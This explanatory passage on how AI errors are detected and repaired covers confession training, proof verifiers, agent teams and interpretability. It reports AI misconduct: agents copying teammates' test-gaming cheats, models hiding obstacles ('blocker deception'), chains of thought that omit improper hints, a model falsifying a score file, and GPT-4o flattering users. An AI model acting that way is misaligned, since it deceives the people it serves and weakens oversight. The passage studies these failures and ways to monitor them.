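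The 64.5% figure also comes from errors that Tsui inserted, and it is not an estimate of how often models miss their own errors. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or needed a different prompt. Presenting a model's work as someone else's helps, but on this evidence it leaves most of the mistakes in place.

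### Rewarding honest reports of faults

A model may detect a fault in its answer and still not report it, particularly if its training rewarded answers that looked successful. OpenAI described a possible remedy in December 2025. It trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to follow an answer with a *confession*, a separate account of whether it had kept to its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer, so hiding a fault earned no extra reward in training.

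On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure alone does not show what share of its faults the model confessed to, which would be nine in ten if it misbehaved in 44% of cases but only half if it misbehaved in 8.8%. Training improved the model's honesty modestly. A confession also cannot include a mistake that the model has not recognised, such as a false date that it treats as true.

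The Chinese company DeepSeek used a related reward to train a model to look for such mistakes in mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with a model that wrote proofs and assessed them in the same response. It tended to rate its proofs as correct even when a separate model, the *verifier*, easily found flaws in them.

The verifier was trained on proofs that mathematicians had marked 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). At first it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark while citing faults that did not exist. Another model, the meta-verifier, therefore checked whether the faults the verifier listed were real and justified the mark. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

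Shao and colleagues then trained the proof-writing model with the reward

0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*.

Here *s* is the verifier's mark for the proof, *s*′ is the mark the model gives itself, and *m* is a score for the quality of its self-criticism. If *m* is 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's mark for the proof | Model's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
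| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model whose proof is wrong earns more reward if it admits the error, and even more if it finds the error and repairs the proof before finishing. This is better than rewarding only the proof, which gives a model no incentive to report its failures.

However, the reward does not encourage the model to report how sure it is. Suppose the model estimates that a proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed. Full marks would yield an average of 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 from the second part of the formula, while a score of 0.5 would yield 0.12 and a zero would yield 0.096. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving itself full marks, despite the 40% chance that the proof is worthless.

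For the hardest problems, DeepSeek's system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs in response to the criticisms, stopping when one passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120; the best human score was 90. On problems it had not fully solved, it usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

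A single model both wrote and checked the proofs in these runs, so a fault it could not recognise would have survived all 64 checks. The strongest evidence is therefore the marks that human mathematicians gave the final proofs, which suggest that such faults were uncommon, at least on 24 competition problems. Mathematics also suits self-criticism because a proof should contain everything a reader needs to judge it, whereas a reader can't judge a summary of a meeting without knowing what people said.

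Newer models still sometimes fail to report problems they must have encountered. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". A missing file is easy to detect, so better proof-checking would not help here. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. As with "Wait", the models could do what was needed once prompted. But someone had to notice the omissions first, and a user who reads only the final report cannot tell that a file was missing if the model leaves that out.

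### Whether a model is right every time

A simple way to test a model's reliability without an answer key is to ask it the same question several times. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. However, a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test 18 models on tasks that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

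The five best models were right between 96% and 98% of the time on a single try. Given several tries, they got at least one answer right in every family. But when Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8%. A typical top model therefore made at least one error in about 19 of the exam's 136 families. For the weakest models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it reliably was up to 80 points.

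The models could therefore answer these questions but did not do so consistently. This inconsistency matters more when a model works as an agent than when it answers a single question. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time.

These figures probably overstate how often the models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted questions that people would be surprised to see a model fail. The exam is still a useful warning against judging a model by its best performance.

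Of the wrong answers, 73% involved recognising what was in a picture. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with questions about text and symbols. This fits the difference between rereading and getting new evidence. A model that has misread the colour of a letter cannot correct the mistake by reasoning for longer from the wrong colour. It would have to examine the picture again, perhaps with a tool that enlarges the relevant part.

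### Whether several models check better than one

Tsui suggests that developers might avoid the blind spot by passing one model's output to another, so that any error comes from outside the model checking it. The simplest version uses copies of the same model. Huang and colleagues compared two ways of combining copies of GPT-3.5 on 1,319 arithmetic problems. In a debate, three copies criticised each other's answers and revised their own. In a vote, the copies answered separately and the most common answer was chosen.

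| Number of answers used | Correct after a debate | Correct after a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single copy got 76.7% right, so voting and debate both helped. With the same number of answers, voting did better than debate, and a second round of debate added nothing. Much of debate's benefit may come from having more answers to choose from. A vote can't correct an error that most of the copies make, a limit it shares with any set of checks that all miss the same errors.

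AI agents increasingly work in teams and build on each other's output, so errors can spread between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how agents respond when a teammate cheats. Across 17 experiments, a total of 20,111 agents running on six leading models had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could honestly submit the correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to get past the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

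Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then gave teams of them a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents on several other models behaved similarly, though Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

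One explanation is that agents take the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat. The first cheats in these teams appeared after agents read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence and an empty record, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in a team without the sentence. Many agents who copied a cheat also cited its acceptance in their written reasoning, although such reasoning does not always reflect the real cause.

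Permission can't be the only cause, because agents also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read all the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an excellent result by most standards, but 34% of the agents that saw the cheats in the record also cheated. They could still learn from the rejected code how to get past a test that honest code could not pass.

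The reviewer stopped each cheat from getting through but left it in the record, where other agents could learn from it. The usual catch rate does not measure this weakness of monitoring. Removing rejected work from the record would probably reduce cheating but not eliminate it, because agents that saw six honest teammates fail the test cheated 14% of the time with no cheat to copy.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When one teammate had cheated and nobody commented, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message in the team's chat naming the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and two messages reduced it to 2. But if the cheat had already been accepted into the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. A note that an honest agent left in the record, above its own code, made almost no difference.

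Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results therefore give little idea of how often this happens in ordinary work.

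### Giving one agent responsibility

A team can also fail without anyone cheating, because each agent leaves a problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of a program. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

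No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, and teams gave up more safety than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7.

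Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this mainly to *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists first studied in bystanders at emergencies. An agent working alone usually tested the finished program, found that it missed patients and tried to fix it. In a team, each programmer tended to work only on its assigned part. Teams were less likely to test the whole program and less likely to fix any harm they found. Across the study's five models, single agents had a 24-point advantage over teams, which fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

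Srinivasan and colleagues then tried a number of remedies:

- **Review:** programmers reviewed each other's work, or the manager or separate reviewers did. This did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.
- **Group chat:** this helped somewhat with the two most capable models but was also unreliable.
- **Shared responsibility:** telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not close the gap either.
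- **A safety lead:** one programmer had responsibility for the safety of the finished program and authority to change any part of it. This was the most effective single measure.
- **A safety lead and a safety document:** the manager also wrote down what the whole system had to achieve. This was the most reliable remedy and brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

The most useful finding for anyone designing checks is that review failed. A reviewer who approves eight parts separately may never run the whole program, which can miss patients even when each part looks fine. The safety lead had both a reason to test the whole program and the power to fix it. The document seems to have worked instead by making agents more cautious in writing their own parts, since it hardly changed how often they tested anything.

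The evidence is weaker on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the largest gap in safety between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but its teams were only 3 points less safe on the news task, so a model's results on one task do not predict its behaviour on another. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and had another Claude model judge from the transcripts whether an agent had ignored or rationalised harm.

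A higher safety score does not always mean a better decision. A program that treated every patient would catch all the sepsis cases, but at four times the target cost. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as their standard, so their remedies show how to make a team act more like one agent. If every agent runs on the same model, a safety lead can make sure somebody tests the finished program, but may still miss a fault that the model does not recognise.

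## Explaining and repairing a trained language model

When a language model goes wrong, its developers need to find out why and stop it from happening again. MYCIN's users could print the rule behind a bad conclusion and edit it. A language model's knowledge isn't written down as rules, so developers have to ask the model to explain its output or study the numbers inside it. They can then change its instructions or weights, or go back to an older version.

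### Hints that models used without mentioning them

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This seems like an ideal explanation because the model produces it while working on the problem. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether chains of thought are faithful, as MYCIN's explanations were.

The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen A. Others were more worrying, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, that the correct answer was A, and that it could decide whether to use this information. If a model first answered D but switched to C when a hint pointed to C, the hint had probably caused the change, and a faithful account of the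 model's reasoning would have mentioned it.

On average, Claude mentioned 25% of the hints it used, and R1 mentioned 39%. For the kind of hint that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Accounts that left out the hints were substantially longer on average, so the models were not omitting them to save space.

When a model mentions hints this rarely, a supervisor learns very little from an account that doesn't mention one. Suppose a model relies on an improper hint in 100 of 1,000 answers and admits it in 25 of those 100. The other 975 accounts mention no hint, but the model used one in 75 of them. The chance that the model used a hint is therefore still 7.7% when its account mentions none, compared with 10% across all answers.

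Anthropic tried to raise the mention rates by training Claude on difficult mathematics and programming, where it would need its written reasoning more. The rates at first rose by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, relative to their starting levels. They then levelled off at 28% and 20%, even with much more training.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they admitted it less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

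### What an incomplete account can still show

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so searching the text for a mention can mislead. A hint may work by changing which argument the model develops. Suppose a hint that a professor favors answer C leads the model to consider C, work out a good argument for it, and rely on that argument. The written argument omits where the idea came from, but it still helped produce the answer, and a reader can check it.

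The argument may be enough for someone checking whether the answer is right, but someone checking whether the model used information it should not have had needs to know about the hint.

Researchers can also test whether a model relies on its reasoning by altering that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If a mistake in the third step changes the final answer, the model was relying on that step, but if the answer stays the same, the step may have made no difference. *Lie to Me* also describes a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, but the study used only one type of hint and one set of questions.

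Task difficulty probably matters as well. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning. When a model can solve a problem only by writing down intermediate steps, those steps should reveal more about how it reached the answer.

Fewer problems may meet this condition as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A UK AI Security Institute report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, uses 25 expert interviews to examine how well today's oversight methods will withstand such advances and how they might deteriorate.

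### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers can study a model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates as it processes text, instead of relying on the model's own account. This is difficult because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore built a more readable substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It used 30 million *features*, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea such as "Texas" or "ends in 9". They drew a graph of how these features influenced each other on a particular prompt, then tested the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the real model. They call this method *circuit tracing*.

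When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed two calculations running in parallel:

- **A rough sum:** a number near 36 plus a number near 60 comes to about 92.
- **An exact last digit:** a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

The model combined them to get 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. But when they traced the answer in this longer exchange, they found the same two calculations as before. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model probably learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sum. The method it explains can therefore differ from the one it uses,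 even when neither method is wrong.

The schoolbook account does justify the answer, since anyone can follow it and confirm that the sum is 95, but it is less useful for repairing the model. Suppose the rough calculation had come to 89 instead of 92. The model would then have answered 85, the closest number ending in 5, which is also what a pupil who forgot to carry the 1 would write. An engineer who believed the model's account would try to teach the model to carry, when the error came from the rough calculation.

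The last-digit feature was also active in text that had nothing to do with written sums, for example when the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting volumes from 1959 gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helped to produce the answer.

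Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues got satisfying insight from circuit tracing on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work to understand. MYCIN could print its reasons during a consultation, but circuit tracing in this form is more like an investigation that people carry out afterwards.

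Examining a model's internal computation can show whether its written account of its reasoning is faithful. When Claude found the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers saw the intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the network. But Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation to find the cosine of a large number when the researchers could find no trace of one.

### Newer ways to read a network

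In 2026, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reported that another model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, uses a related method of addition. The model represents a number by its remainders after division by several other numbers. For 17, the remainders include 1 after division by 2, 2 after division by 5, and 7 after division by 10. The model adds the remainders for each divisor separately, and the results together identify the sum. It uses the same mechanism for dates. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

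The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, so this resembles the half of Claude's method that finds the last digit exactly. Goodfire could change the month the model named by altering these internal values, but it had to make them many times their natural size, and it calls its account incomplete.

Single neurons may also be easier to understand than researchers have claimed. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons respond selectively and predictably, and that short descriptions can capture what they do. If this holds widely, researchers will have less need for a substitute network that only approximates the real one.

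Another method turns activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training two copies of a model together. The first copy writes a description of a set of activations, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. More accurate reconstructions earn a higher reward.

As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, this training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A description can help with the reconstruction even if part of it is false. One description attributed a phrase about wearing a white jacket to a text that did not contain it. A reader can catch that mistake by looking at the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to check.

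Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, auditors who used the new method identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

The method has already helped with one real repair. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible.

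Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a third approach. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, researchers found the internal pattern that makes Claude more likely to say that word later, which let them list the words whose patterns were active at any moment. When they asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared on the list, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6.

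In a pre-release test of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, but the model edited the file that held the score instead. As it typed the false figures, "manipulation" appeared on the list. A monitor that reads such lists could catch some misconduct that the model does not mention.

However, these patterns make up less than a tenth of the network's activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it lost nearly all its ability to reason in several steps. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The list therefore shows some of the steps in a model's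 reasoning but misses most of its routine processing.

Two leading research teams no longer treat complete understanding of models as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved from reverse-engineering networks to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now focuses on detecting misbehaviour that models don't put into words and finding its causes.

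### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

A developer can sometimes remove a fault without understanding it. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what changed in the update. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which it scores their answers on several measures, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early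 assessment was that together they had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 9 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 10. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 8.2 to 6.8. If it counts for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 8 to 7. Developers can therefore cause a model to flatter people without telling it to, just by giving approval too much weight.

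OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons. Its automatic tests of behaviour generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tried the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But OpenAI had treated users' approval as a sign of quality in both the training and this trial, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to do well in the trial.

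Some of the expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, had said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this vague objection against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine.

OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave already discouraged flattery, but the company had no release test for it.

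OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and watched how people used it over the weekend. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This change reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days.

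OpenAI then promised several changes to its procedure:

- It would treat deception, unreliability and problems of personality as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely.
- It would add tests for flattery and give more weight to the testers' impressions.
- It might let volunteers try some updates before general release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

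These are sensible responses to this failure, and the first also applies to faults nobody has thought to test for. But OpenAI acknowledged that its tests would still miss some problems, which it would discover only through use. That is acceptable when the company can reverse a mistake in a few days, though restoring the old model could not undo any decisions users had already made on the new one's advice.

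### Changing a single fact

In *knowledge editing*, researchers try to correct one false statement without replacing the whole model. They find where the network seems to store a fact and change some of the weights there.

Suppose a footballer moves from Barcelona to Inter Miami. One layer of the network receives a list of numbers *k*, representing the question of which team he plays for, and multiplies it by the layer's weights *W*. The result, *Wk*, leads the model to say "Barcelona". The editor chooses a new result, *v*, that leads to "Inter Miami", and changes the weights so that *k* now produces *v*. The simplest way to do this also changes the layer's output for any other question *k*′, by

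(*v* − *Wk*) × (*k*′ · *k*) / (*k* · *k*).

The fraction measures how much the two questions overlap inside the network. If the overlap is 0.4, the other question receives 40% of the change, and if there is no overlap, its answer stays the same.

After the move, the player's league should change but his nationality should not. The network's overlaps come from training, though, and need not follow this logic. Even a large overlap with the question about his league may not help, because it pushes that answer towards "Inter Miami" rather than the name of an American league. The edited model may therefore give the correct new club and still say that he plays in the Spanish league.

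*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure with five editing methods on GPT-J, a small and fairly old model. On average, only 62.5% of the related facts changed as they should have. Of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same, 64.7% changed.

Suppose the player's move affects three other facts and leaves five nearby ones alone. Before the edit, the model gives four outdated answers: the club and its three consequences. At the average rates, an edit that corrects the club would leave about 1.1 consequences outdated and spoil about 3.2 of the five unaffected facts, for a total of about 4.4 wrong answers. With GLAME, the best of the five methods on both measures, the total would be about 3.7, an improvement too small to justify much effort.

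These rates apply only to facts close to the edited one, not to everything the model knows. They also come from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. Huang, Liu and colleagues propose a method that plans changes to a group of related facts together and rejects an edit if the plan seems unlikely to work. They report improvements of at least 7% on both measures, but that would still leave many errors.

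An experiment by Anthropic suggests that some changes can carry over much better. Researchers replaced the internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while Claude was answering four questions. Claude then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. All four answers changed correctly because they used the same pattern. But this was a temporary change of topic, and Claude had already learned the four facts about China. Permanently changing one fact about France is harder because most of what the model has learned about France has to stay the same.

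### Choosing a repair

The four main repairs differ a great deal in how fast they work and what else they change.

| Repair | Speed | Precision | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding instructions | Hours or less | Can state an exact condition, but the model may not follow it | Can alter other answers, and leaves the underlying fault in place |
| Withdrawing a version | About a day for GPT-4o | Low, because it reverses every change in the update | Loses the update's improvements and brings back older faults |
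| Editing a fact | Much quicker than retraining | Aims at one fact | Leaves some consequences outdated and damages nearby facts |
| Retraining | Usually the slowest | Suits general habits better than single facts | Can create new faults anywhere |

Editing would not have helped OpenAI, because a tendency to flatter is not a fact stored in one place. Training can change such tendencies, sometimes in unexpected ways. Anthropic trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in tests, although it had not been trained on its behaviour in the tasks themselves. But training can also have broad effects that nobody wants, as it did in the GPT-4o update.

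Fully retraining a model is often too expensive when only a few facts are outdated. A developer can instead put the new facts in the model's instructions, and the model can work out their consequences. This becomes impractical with thousands of corrections, because the model has to process them every time it is used. XCON's maintainers also found that corrections accumulate and affect each other, but they could at least search for the rules involved.

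OpenAI used the repairs in a sensible order. New instructions reduced the harm within hours, and withdrawing the update removed the fault while the company worked out the cause. The restored version was also the only option whose behaviour OpenAI already knew from use by millions of people, whereas a newly edited or retrained model might have had faults that nobody had seen.

A developer can withdraw a model in this way only if it has kept the old version and controls every copy of the new one. OpenAI met both conditions because it ran ChatGPT on computers it controlled. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can release a corrected version but cannot make people stop using the faulty one.
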